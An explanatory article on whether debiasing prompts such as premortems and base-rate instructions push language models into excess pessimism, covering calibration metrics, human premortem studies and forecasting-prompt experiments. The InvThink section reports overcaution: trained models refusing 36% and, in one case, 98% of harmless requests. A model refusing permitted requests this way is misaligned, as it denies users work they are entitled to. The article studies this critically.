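# When debiasing prompts make language models too pessimistic

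## What the prompts ask for and how overcorrection can be recognised

A debiasing prompt is an instruction that a user adds to a request to reduce a known error of judgment in the answer. When the request concerns a plan, the error is usually optimism. Large language models often write plans in which little goes wrong and overestimate the chance of success. Users try to correct this by telling the model to imagine failure, to start from how similar projects turned out, or simply to beware of optimism. These prompts can overcorrect, either by replacing optimism with pessimism or by lowering the model's ratings of good and bad plans alike.

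Take a small software launch. A user asks for a plan to release an invoicing app for freelancers, with two developers and eight weeks, and wants to know how likely the team is to ship on time. The model returns a tidy weekly schedule and an estimate of 80%. The user could have added any of these:

- A premortem instruction: "The eight weeks are over and the launch has failed. Explain why, then revise the plan." The model now has to write down causes. Perhaps the app store rejects the first build, or the tax rules of a second country take ten days that the schedule lacks.
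- A base-rate instruction: "First say how often launches like this one ship on time, and start from that figure." The answer now contains a reference class (the set of similar past cases) and a base rate (how often the outcome occurred among them). Forecasters call this order of work the outside view.
- A warning: "Language models tend to be too optimistic. Correct for that."

The warning implies that the estimate should be lower but gives no facts about the app, so the model has to guess how many points to take off and whether the estimate was too high in the first place. The premortem states the failure as a fact, and a model will supply causes for it whether or not the plan has a serious flaw. A base-rate instruction is only as good as the figure the model produces, since the user has usually not provided one.

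The premortem comes from management practice. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts it with the ordinary critique session: instead of asking what might go wrong, the team assumes that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong. Klein recommended this largely because he thought too many people keep their reservations to themselves during planning. *Premortem*, a worksheet from the American research organisation MITRE, sets the failure two years ahead and lists uncovering hidden assumptions among its purposes.

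People who use the exercise with a language model need another reason for it, because a model has no colleagues to offend. In *Premortem*, an instruction file for Claude on skills.sh, a user writes that the exercise breaks the model's "default agreeableness". The file reports no test, so it is evidence only of what users hope for. Measurements do support the worry behind it, however. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had copies of Gemini 3 Pro review finished code that the same model had written. The reviewers estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of the code passed.

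Researchers' versions of these prompts differ from the everyday ones, sometimes in ways that matter a lot for overcorrection. In the premortem from *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the model imagines that the event has definitely happened and traces how, then does the same for the event definitely not happening. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) contains a similar prompt, in which the consensus forecast has turned out badly wrong, once because it was too high and once because it was too low. Unlike Klein's version, neither prompt is designed to push the answer in one direction, so a good result for a two-sided premortem is weak evidence about the one-sided kind.

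The warnings also vary. Schoenegger and colleagues told the model, "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction." Overconfidence is a different error from optimism. A forecaster who gives 5% to things that happen a quarter of the time is overconfident, and correcting that error raises the estimate. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) warned about optimism itself in *OptimismBench*, a set of short scenarios for detecting a lean towards good or bad outcomes. They told the model that AI systems overestimate positive outcomes and asked it to correct for this, but also not to default to optimistic or pessimistic estimates. *PreFlect* (2026), a method for agents (models that act through software tools), has a different safeguard. A "hyper-vigilant" reviewer examines the plan before the agent carries it out, and the instructions limit the reviewer to at most the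 two most critical errors.

### Four kinds of excess caution

People call an answer too cautious for at least four reasons, and only some of them involve a probability.

A model's estimate may be too low. For example, it might give a launch a 25% chance of shipping on time when about half of launches with that much preparation do.

The model may instead pull its estimates towards 50%. This looks like caution when the estimate for a promising plan drops from 85% to 60%, but it also raises the estimate for a hopeless plan from 5% to 30%, which is more optimistic. The average over many plans may not change, but the estimates are less decisive because they commit less strongly to success or failure.

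The list of risks may fill up with unlikely items. Suppose the premortem for an invoicing app returns twenty risks, and only three could plausibly delay the app. Even if no number in the answer changes, the reader spends time on seventeen useless items and may overlook one of the three.

Finally, the schedule may contain padding, which is time or money beyond what the evidence supports, such as fourteen weeks for eight weeks of work. Padding tends to raise the stated probability of finishing on time, because a team is more likely to meet a later date. So one answer can combine a badly padded schedule with a 95% chance of meeting it, and a researcher who looked only at the probability would call that answer optimistic.

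There is some direct evidence that these come apart. Under the base-rate prompt of Schoenegger and colleagues, the mean forecast fell from 45.3% to 42.8%, which looks like a move towards gloom. Yet the forecasts also moved further from 50%, from 13.4 to 15.9 percentage points on average, so the models had become more willing to commit. (The questions concerned events such as elections and temperatures, so a lower number there means "less likely" and not "worse".)

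Cho and Koshiyama asked for the chance of a good outcome and, separately, for the chance of the matching bad outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 43% for the good outcomes and 49% for the bad ones. They interpreted this as the model underrating opportunities without overrating risks. This interpretation assumes that 50% is the neutral point for both questions, which can't be checked because the scenarios are invented and have no real outcomes. They also varied the question in a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. All seven models gave more weight to opportunities when asked to weigh them against risks, but six of the seven leaned against acting when asked how strongly they would recommend it. Ten scenarios are few, but the result is a reason not to treat caution as a single quantity that a prompt raises or lowers.

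### When a lower number is a mistake

A fall from 80% to 50% after a debiasing prompt could be the right correction, an overcorrection or too small a correction. Telling which requires comparing the new number with an outside reference point, because the size of the fall is not enough. There are two possible reference points.

One way to recognise overcorrection is to compare the model's answer with what actually happened. A list of risks can be checked against the faults in the plan and the problems that came up later, and a schedule against the time the work took. Probabilities are harder to check because a single case is almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right. If the estimated chance of shipping on time is 30% and the team ships on time, the estimate may still have been right. Checking it takes many cases, to see whether events given a 30% chance happen about three times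 in ten.

The other candidate is a consistency rule. The chance that the launch succeeds and the chance that it fails must add up to 100%, and a researcher can ask for the two in separate conversations and add them. In one example from OptimismBench, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and, in a separate conversation, a 20% chance of not passing. These add up to only 92%, so at least one of the answers is too low. The check doesn't require knowing outcomes, so it works even for plans that nobody will carry out. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it misses errors that leave the total at 100%. A model that gives a 10% chance of passing and a 90% chance of not passing meets the rule even if most such students pass.

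### The measures

In the formulas below, *p* is a stated probability between 0 and 1, *y* is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and *N* is the number of cases.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster can expect the lowest score only by stating probabilities that match the true frequencies.

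Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a question: when the model says 40%, does it turn out to be right 40% of the time? The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, takes the gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

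ECE = Σ (cases in bin / N) × |success rate in bin − mean estimate in bin|

A lower ECE is again better. ECE uses the absolute value of the difference, so it treats an estimate 20 points too high and one 20 points too low as equally bad. It therefore helps to report the signed difference too, which is the mean estimate minus the success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this difference overconfidence, but "signed gap" is a more neutral name because it can be negative.

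Discrimination is the ability to rate successes above failures. Its score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), has a simple reading despite the name. Draw one success and one failure at random, and AUROC is how often the success has the higher estimate:

AUROC = (pairs with the success rated higher + half the tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting a tie as half is standard, but some papers leave it out of the printed formula. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), for example, counts only pairs in which the success is rated strictly higher. Read literally, that formula would give 0 rather than 0.5 to a model that rates everything the same, and a study of excess caution has to score such models.

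Decisiveness, for probability forecasts, is the mean distance from 50%:

Distance = (1/N) × Σ |p − 0.5|

This one has no better or worse direction. A model can be very decisive and wrong.

### Ten plans

Suppose a user has ten plans, three of which will succeed, and a model gives each plan a 70% chance of success. The rating is off by 0.3 for each success and by 0.7 for each failure. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, which is (3 × 0.09 + 7 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.37. As the user adds stronger debiasing prompts, the model lowers every rating to 50%, then 30%, then 10%. The last row of the table shows a model that has learned something about the individual plans. The approval column assumes that any plan rated at least 50% goes ahead.

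| Ratings | Signed gap | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Distance from 50% | Plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70% | +40 points | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 20 points | 3 good, 7 bad |
| All 50% | +20 points | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 points | 3 good, 7 bad |
| All 30% | 0 points | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 points | none |
| All 10% | −20 points | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 40 points | none |
| Successes 50%, failures 20% | −1 point | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1 | 21 points | 3 good |

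The rows for 50% and 10% have the same Brier score and ECE, though one model is still too optimistic and the other has overcorrected. If a study reported only that a prompt cut the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.25, the improvement would be real, but readers would need the signed gap to tell whether the prompt had corrected too little or too much.

The row for 30% has an ECE of zero but is useless for choosing among plans. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that constant confidence equal to the overall success rate always gives zero ECE and always gives good and bad cases identical scores. They saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that penalised miscalibrated confidence. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly shifted among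 a few confidence values it used often. Although this result came from training rather than prompting, a fall in ECE without a rise in AUROC is the pattern to look for after a debiasing prompt.

The most useful row has a worse ECE than the row for 30%. Its model rates successes 50%, which is too low because all of them succeed, and failures 20%, which is too high because none does. Both errors raise the ECE. If all ten plans are put in one wide bin, the same ratings have an ECE of 0.01, because the mean estimate of 29% nearly matches the success rate of 30%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this dependence on the choice of bins among the main weaknesses of ECE. It is very strong with ten cases and weakens only slowly as the sample grows.

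The Brier score does better here because it contains both properties. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a standard way to split it:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between stated and observed frequencies, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution is how far the success rates of differently rated groups lie from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how many cases succeed; if three in ten do, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier score splits exactly into these three terms when all the estimates within a bin are equal, as they are here. A model that gives every plan the same rating has a resolution of zero, so lowering all the ratings together can reduce its Brier score to 0.21 at best. The last row scores lower because its resolution is 0.21, the maximum for these plans, so its Brier score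 is just its reliability error of 0.10.

Real confidence signals can also differ in important ways that ECE doesn't show. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models state in words with two other signals, one from their behaviour and one from their internal states. The ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, yet the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the stated confidence. The ECE comparison is imperfect because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.

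### Uniform and differential shifts

A debiasing prompt causes a uniform shift if it lowers confidence by the same amount for plans that succeed and plans that fail, for example from 70% to 30% on every plan. It causes a differential shift if confidence falls further for the plans that fail, for example from 70% to 20% on the failures but only to 50% on the successes. Kaddour and colleagues drew this distinction for coding agents that had to look for bugs before rating their work, and found that the kind of shift depended on the model.

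A uniform shift doesn't require a language model, because the user could subtract 40 points from every estimate by hand if past cases had shown 40 to be the right amount. For a differential shift, the prompt has to bring out something about the particular plan that the first answer left out, such as the missing ten days for foreign tax rules. A premortem may do this, which is the best reason to expect it to work better than a bare warning. It may not, though, because a model can also write ten plausible causes of failure for a sound plan and lower its estimate as much as it would for a flawed one.

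A uniform shift can do damage even when the model can tell good plans from bad. Suppose it rated the three successes 80% and the seven failures 60%, and a warning lowers every rating by 40 points. AUROC stays at 1, and the Brier score falls from 0.26 to 0.14, a large improvement. But the rule of approving plans rated 50% or more, which used to approve all ten, now rejects them all, including the three good ones. The user can fix this by approving everything above 30%. In the row of the table where every plan is rated 30%, no threshold would approve the three good plans without also approving the seven bad ones.

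Whether approving nothing is a loss depends on the stakes. If a success gains as much as a failure loses, approving all ten plans gains three units and loses seven, so a user who approves none is four units better off. With ratings that separated the successes from the failures, the user would have gained three units. Overcorrecting from a rating of 30% to 10% does no harm here, because the user rejects all ten plans at either rating. If a success gains three times what a failure loses, any plan with a chance above 25% is worth trying, and the user should lower the approval threshold to match. At a rating of 30%, the user then approves all ten plans, gaining nine units and losing seven. At 10%, the user approves none and gives up the net gain of two units.

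Kaddour and colleagues recorded this kind of overcorrection in coding agents, though no debiasing prompt caused it. They asked for estimates of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agents' steps. With Claude Opus 4.5, the mean estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while 27% of the tasks succeeded, so the estimates went from 31 points too high on average to 10 points too low. They fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), when useful doubt would do the reverse. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, but ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21.

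## Tests of the premortem in people and in safety-trained models

A premortem is useful if the failures people imagine include the ones that threaten the plan. Most experiments have instead measured how many reasons for failure people list or how much their confidence falls, which are both easier to measure.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

The premortem relies on what psychologists call prospective hindsight, in which a person imagines that a future event has already happened and then explains it. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested this in 1989. Collins reports in *The premortem* that their participants gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen.

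Klein cited this experiment in 2007 as the research behind his method, but he described the result differently, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment doesn't support the word "correctly". Someone who gives thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found three more real dangers or made three up. A count of reasons also doesn't measure forecasting ability, since a person can give more reasons for an outcome without getting better at judging how likely it is.

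The best-known number in favour of the premortem therefore fits a long list of doubtful risks as well as it fits a better plan.

Klein's own evidence that the reasons can be right is anecdotal. In one session, a team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that an algorithm for military planners would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, and the project went on to succeed. Here the exercise got people to share information they already had, which it can't do for a model working alone.

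Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) did check the quality of the reasons. According to Collins, they put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior faculty scored the risks without knowing which technique had produced them. A risk counted as good only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

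The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed better changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had named the severe problems that the original planners missed, and the premortem teams did better there too. This is the best human evidence that the exercise can find real flaws. But the experiment was small, since 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, and a count of good risks doesn't show how many poor ones the teams also listed.

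Reports from practice are favourable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. A review of past sessions can't by itself show what the same teams would have found with another method.

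### Does imagining failure do more than thinking again?

Any second look at a plan might lower confidence in it, so a test of the premortem needs a control group that reviews the plan without imagining failure or success. If that group loses just as much confidence, imagining failure had no additional effect on confidence. A group that imagines success is a less clear comparison because the exercise may raise its confidence. The gap between the two groups would then combine a fall in one with a rise in the other.

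Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions, including a demanding control in which students listed only the plan's disadvantages. By Collins's account, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing disadvantages or listing pros and cons did. Since the students in the disadvantages group were also looking for faults, the extra fall probably came from assuming that the plan had failed.

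However, that assumption contains no information about the plan, so the larger fall in confidence was no better justified than the smaller one unless the assumption helped the students notice more real flaws. Confidence rose again after the students wrote down solutions, most of all in the premortem group. The order also matters when a user asks a model for a rating. If the model gives its estimate after listing the failures but before fixing them, it is rating a plan that the user no longer intends to carry out.

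In a smaller experiment, described in *Premortem: Evaluating two structured analytic techniques for group brainstorming*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) showed 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their password. The students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100. They then imagined the plan failing completely, imagined it succeeding completely, or did an unrelated task as a control, and rated their confidence again. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the other two (p = 0.024), and only the failure group differed from the control.

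Keysor and colleagues also compared people who did the premortem alone with people who did it in groups, and found no significant difference in confidence. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who uses the exercise with a single model, but the comparison included only 43 students, too few to establish that the two formats work equally well.

The largest set of studies is the poster *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer. It covers 2,345 people in four studies, the last of them a pilot:

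| Task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Predicting the NBA basketball playoffs | 937 |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 |
| Achieving a personal health goal | 615 |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 |

Each study used three of four conditions: imagining a bad outcome, imagining a good one, imagining the outcome without a hint that it was good or bad, and doing no exercise. Participants made a prediction or set a goal, and those who imagined an outcome wrote at least two reasons for it. They could also respond to it, for instance by researching the question or changing their prediction. The measure of confidence varied with the task. In the anagram pilot, it was how many of 20 anagrams people expected to solve.

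Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not affect whether people acted to improve their results. It also changed their explanations. People who imagined failure more often blamed things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) later presented this work under the same title in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*.

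For a planner, the finding on action is the most worrying, because the participants became less confident but did nothing more to succeed. It may not carry over fully to project plans. Someone who predicts basketball results can revise a prediction but can't help a team win, and luck is a good explanation for many wrong sports predictions. The health goals are closer to a plan, since people can change what they do. Even so, a premortem that lists causes nobody can act on is a bad one. "The app store changed its rules without notice" might be true of the invoicing app, but it gives the two developers little to do.

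None of these experiments on confidence shows whether the premortem overcorrects. The sports predictions had outcomes, but the poster compares confidence only between groups, not with the results. The students who judged the lockdown and password plans had no outcome to compare their confidence with.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing as practitioners about premortems for national security strategy, also warn that participants may use one to dilute a plan or prolong the process in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They add that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside. Their warning is based on experience, not measurement. Confidence ratings would miss this loss of upside, because a diluted plan can have a higher chance of success by attempting less.

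### Imagining success as a counterweight

Some people propose reversing the exercise to correct excess pessimism, since assuming success might make people more hopeful if assuming failure can make them gloomier. Someone who is certain that a technology won't exist within fifty years would imagine that it exists twenty years from now and explain how it came about. For the invoicing app, the instruction would be: "The eight weeks are over and the launch went well. Explain how." One answer might be that the team left the second country for a later release, an option that a list of failures could easily omit.

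The evidence for this remedy is thin. In the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, students who imagined success did not differ from those who did an unrelated task, but with about 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The Gandhi studies found a wide gap between imagined failure and imagined success. Imagining success may have raised confidence, but the gap could also come mostly from imagined failure lowering it. Neither team set out to recruit people who were already too pessimistic, which is the group the remedy is for.

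Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested a broader exercise that they present as a success-oriented alternative to the premortem. In an "event preview", a team describes what it expects and the results it wants, then discusses what could help, what could get in the way and what to do. In the experiment, 119 teams of three solved as many puzzles as they could in a fixed time, some after a preview and some without one. On average, teams that did a preview appeared to perform and communicate better. But no team did a premortem, and the preview also included discussing obstacles, so the result can't be credited to imagining success.

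The reversed instruction also has the same weakness as the original, because a model can explain the success of a bad plan as fluently as the failure of a good one. Even if the two instructions push an estimate in opposite directions, their effects may not cancel. A more cautious approach is to collect both sets of reasons and check them against the plan before asking for any number. *Pre mortem identifying opportunities and risks* (2018), a post on a UK government blog about digital health, describes a similar session in which some teams explained success and others explained failure. For future sessions, it recommends letting people switch sides after voting on the ideas. The premortem that Schoenegger and colleagues tested in forecasting covers both outcomes, but the improvement was small and not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

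### Models that list harms before they answer

*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the premortem to language models, but has them imagine giving a harmful answer, such as advice that breaks a profession's code of ethics, rather than a plan going wrong. Its results therefore can't show whether a premortem corrects an optimistic plan. They are still useful here because they include some of the drawbacks of thinking about failure first, in a task where those drawbacks are easier to count.

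The InvThink prompt tells the model to list specific ways the request could lead to an unsafe, incorrect or unethical answer, explain the consequences of each, set rules to prevent them, and then answer the user under those rules. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a strong chemical reaction with kitchen items. With only the list of harms, Qwen3-8B described a mixture that gives off chlorine gas, with a warning, but when it also had the analysis of consequences, it offered baking soda and vinegar. This is a single example, but it fits the result from the lockdown study, where the work done after the list also mattered.

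Kim and colleagues tested the InvThink prompt by itself on three small open models. They used TRIDENT, a set of harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, and had three other language models score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.22 with no added instruction, 2.62 with a plain safety instruction and 2.19 with InvThink. This is the paper's closest comparison between a premortem and a bare warning, and the premortem did better.

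Every request in TRIDENT is harmful, though, so a model that refused everything would do very well. Similarly, a model that gave every plan a 10% chance of success would do well on a set of plans that all failed. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test that includes questions on health, privacy and law, does not reward refusals. The InvThink prompt beat the plain instruction on SafetyBench by six percentage points with Gemma-7B-it, but by only one point with each of the two Qwen models. The choice of prompt barely changed the safety scores of the larger OpenAI models in the study, including o3 and GPT-5.

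Asking for more lines of harm reasoning did not keep helping either. Kim and colleagues tested 1 to 11 lines on Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model was safest with two to five lines, and its safety declined slightly beyond that. The researchers suggest that too many lines may leave a large model with contradictory considerations. The test scored only safety, so it does not measure any downside of a longer list for the reader.

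Training produced larger reductions in harm than prompting did. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote worked examples in the InvThink format, with an average of 2.4 harms per request, and the small models learned to imitate them through fine-tuning. Some models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from the rewards they receive. The reward depended only on how harmless a moderation system judged the final answer to be, so a helpful answer received no extra reward.

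The figures for Qwen-3-8B show gains but are incomplete. A dash marks a combination for which Kim and colleagues give no figure.

| Version of Qwen-3-8B | Harmfulness (1–5, lower is better) | Mean reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 3.12 | 61% | – |
| Plain safety instruction | 2.39 | – | – |
| InvThink prompt | 2.02 | – | – |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 1.95 | 56% | – |
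| InvThink fine-tuning | 1.58 | 61% | – |
| InvThink fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.22 | 63% | 36% |

Reasoning accuracy is the average score on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by five points, while the InvThink versions barely lowered it. Kim and colleagues ran this comparison only once, so the apparent gain from 61% to 63% could easily be noise. The comparison covers only trained models, so it doesn't show whether pasting the InvThink prompt into a conversation makes a model reason better or worse.

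Kim and colleagues tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. After both stages of training, Qwen-3-8B refused 93% of the harmful requests but also 36% of the harmless ones. When they changed the reward to penalise refusals of safe requests, refusals of harmless requests fell to 32% and refusals of harmful ones to 92%. Without a figure for the untrained model, it's unclear how much of this the training caused. But a model that refuses about a third of these harmless requests is clearly too cautious, and its harmfulness score of 1.22 doesn't reflect that.

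A separate experiment had a much worse result. Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned on InvThink examples that all ended in refusals, refused every harmful request and 98% of the harmless ones. If a refusal counts as rating a request harmful, this model has an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. The same calculation gives 0.78 for Qwen-3-8B after reinforcement learning. The models and their training data differ, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning fixed the problem.

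Kim and colleagues designed that experiment to test whether listing harms matters or any structured thinking would work as well. They rewrote 23,063 training examples so that the model listed positive goals instead of harms, and kept the requests and the total length the same. The model trained on goals refused exactly the same shares of harmful and harmless requests as the model trained on harms. Its harmfulness score was slightly lower, at 1.01 against 1.23. Whether a model lists harms or goals might not matter, but both models refused nearly everything, which left little room for a difference. Kim and colleagues did not test the list of goals as a prompt, so the experiment does not show whether a user should choose a premortem or its reverse.

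## Thirty-eight forecasting prompts compared

Schoenegger and colleagues tested a premortem, a base-rate instruction and several warnings on the same questions. None of the questions concerned a user's project plan, but the researchers scored every forecast against what happened. The human experiments on confidence had no outcomes to check answers against.

### The questions and the prompts

The researchers sampled 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for predicting future events. The questions date from 8 December 2024 and resolved that month. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered them in the first of two studies. The models' training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so they could not have memorised the answers. The prompts supplied no news.

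In the control prompt, the researchers asked only for a percentage. Each of the other 37 prompts reworded it or added an instruction, usually a short one. The base-rate prompt included the question "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and an instruction to start from that figure and adjust it for the case at hand. A related prompt, which the researchers call frequency-based reasoning, used the question "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"

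The premortem prompt asked the model to explain why the event "has definitely occurred" a year from now, and then what "prevented this outcome". Three of the combined prompts in the second study contain the same two instructions, so neither study tests imagined failure alone. The one-year timeframe also fits the questions badly, since they resolved within weeks.

One of the warnings was to be "cautious of overconfidence". Another, against anchoring (leaning too heavily on a first number or assumption), was to "focus only on the evidence provided", although the prompt provided nothing except the question.

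### More decisive forecasts, with one exception

The table gives the average forecast under each prompt and its average distance from 50%, the measure of decisiveness.

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Premortem, both outcomes | 46.9% | 15.4 points |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 points |
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | 42.7% | 15.2 points |
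| Several reference classes | 44.3% | 13.9 points |
| Overconfidence warning | 45.8% | 13.7 points |
| Anchoring warning | 44.1% | 11.9 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | 17.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points |

The premortem and base-rate prompts both made forecasts more decisive, moving them further from 50% on average. Of the 37 treatments, 34 made forecasts more decisive than the control did, and plain step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect than either of these two prompts. Perhaps writing out reasons before answering makes a model's forecasts more decisive, whatever the reasons are about.

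The overconfidence warning barely changed the forecasts. It raised the mean by half a point and the distance from 50% by 0.3 points. Its effect on individual scores also varied less than that of any other prompt, including an instruction to read the question twice. The anchoring warning was the only one of the 37 that clearly pushed forecasts towards 50%. This is a reasonable response, because a model that sets aside its assumptions and has no evidence has little reason to move away from 50%.

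The averages also rule out a uniform shift for the premortem. If every forecast had risen by the same 1.6 points, the mean distance from 50% could have grown by at most 1.6 points, but it grew by 2.0. Under the base-rate prompt, the mean forecast fell by 2.5 points and the mean distance from 50% grew by the same amount. A uniform fall could produce that only if no control forecast was above 50%, and many were. So both prompts changed some forecasts more than others. A differential shift requires this, but it isn't sufficient evidence of one, because the forecasts could have moved apart in the wrong direction.

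### Did accuracy improve?

Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered two analyses. Both use the squared error under each prompt minus the error under the control for the same question and model, so a negative difference means a better Brier score than the control. The simpler analysis averages these differences and tests whether the average differs from zero. The main analysis is a mixed-effects model, which estimates each prompt's effect while allowing the typical difference to vary by question and model.

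| Prompt | Change in Brier score, simple test | Change in Brier score, mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.019 (significant) | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | −0.016 (significant) | −0.011 |
| Premortem, both outcomes | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Several reference classes | −0.009 | −0.004 |
| "Take a deep breath" | −0.009 | −0.005 |
| Anchoring warning | −0.005 | +0.001 |
| Overconfidence warning | −0.004 | 0.000 |
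| Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 (significant) | +0.030 (significant) |

"Significant" here means statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts. By that standard, the "base rate first" prompt helped in the simple test but not in the main one.

The usual explanation would be that the simple test overstates the evidence, because it treats 390 differences as independent when they come from only 100 questions. If a base rate helps one model with a question about a vaccine, it probably helps the other three too. In the extreme case where all four models always reacted alike, the 390 differences would amount to about 100 independent ones, and the test statistic would drop from 3.0 to about 1.5, too low for significance.

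That is a good reason to distrust the simple test, but the two results differ because the estimates differ. The standard error for the base-rate prompt works out at about 0.005 in both analyses, while the mixed-model estimate for every prompt is about 0.005 higher than the simple average. Averaged over the 37 prompts, the simple differences are about −0.005 and the mixed-model estimates about zero. The mixed model seems to have counted the improvement that the prompts shared as an effect of the questions and language models. If so, 0.016 is the base-rate prompt's advantage over the control, and 0.011 is its advantage over a typical alternative prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues do not discuss the gap, so this is an inference from their tables.

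The main analysis also appears to correct for multiple comparisons twice. The "base rate first" prompt has a test statistic of −2.07, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. Correcting once for 37 prompts gives 0.253, which the table lists as the uncorrected p-value. Correcting again gives 0.774, the value listed as corrected. The result isn't significant at 0.253 either, so the conclusion stands, but 0.774 makes the evidence for an effect look weaker than it is.

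"Take a deep breath" is a useful check because the prompt contains nothing about forecasting, yet it improved the Brier score by 0.009 in the simple test. All 37 prompts share one set of control answers, and 25 of them beat those answers on average. If the control answers happened to be slightly poor, every other prompt would look better than it is. The premortem's lead over "Take a deep breath" is 0.004, too small to take seriously. The base-rate prompt's lead of 0.007 is a little more encouraging.

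A gain of 0.016 would matter if it were real, because the models beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.02 to 0.04. Averaged over all prompts, their Brier scores ranged from 0.208 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.227 for Llama 3.1 405B, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

The Bayesian prompt produced the most decisive forecasts of all, and they were among the least accurate. Like base rate first, it begins with a probability based on historical data. It then asks for an updated estimate after "each new piece of information", but the prompt includes none, so the model has to supply its own. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Another possibility is that the models treated several versions of one consideration as separate evidence and moved the estimate each time. In practice, the two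 prompts differ in whether the model adjusts the base rate once or many times.

### Two base-rate instructions at once

The second study tested 18 longer prompts against the control, many of which combined prompts that had looked promising. It also added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering.

One prompt combined the base-rate and frequency instructions. The model had to state how often similar events happen, adjust for the case, and then say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen. The mean forecast was 38.4%, compared with about 43% for each instruction alone in the first study.

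The lower forecasts were not reliably more accurate. The estimated improvement was 0.004 in the mixed model, far from significant. In the simple test it was about 0.01, not significant even before correction, whereas each instruction alone had produced an improvement of at least 0.016. The comparison between studies is only approximate because two of the six models were new. Still, the second instruction seems to have lowered the forecasts further without making them more accurate.

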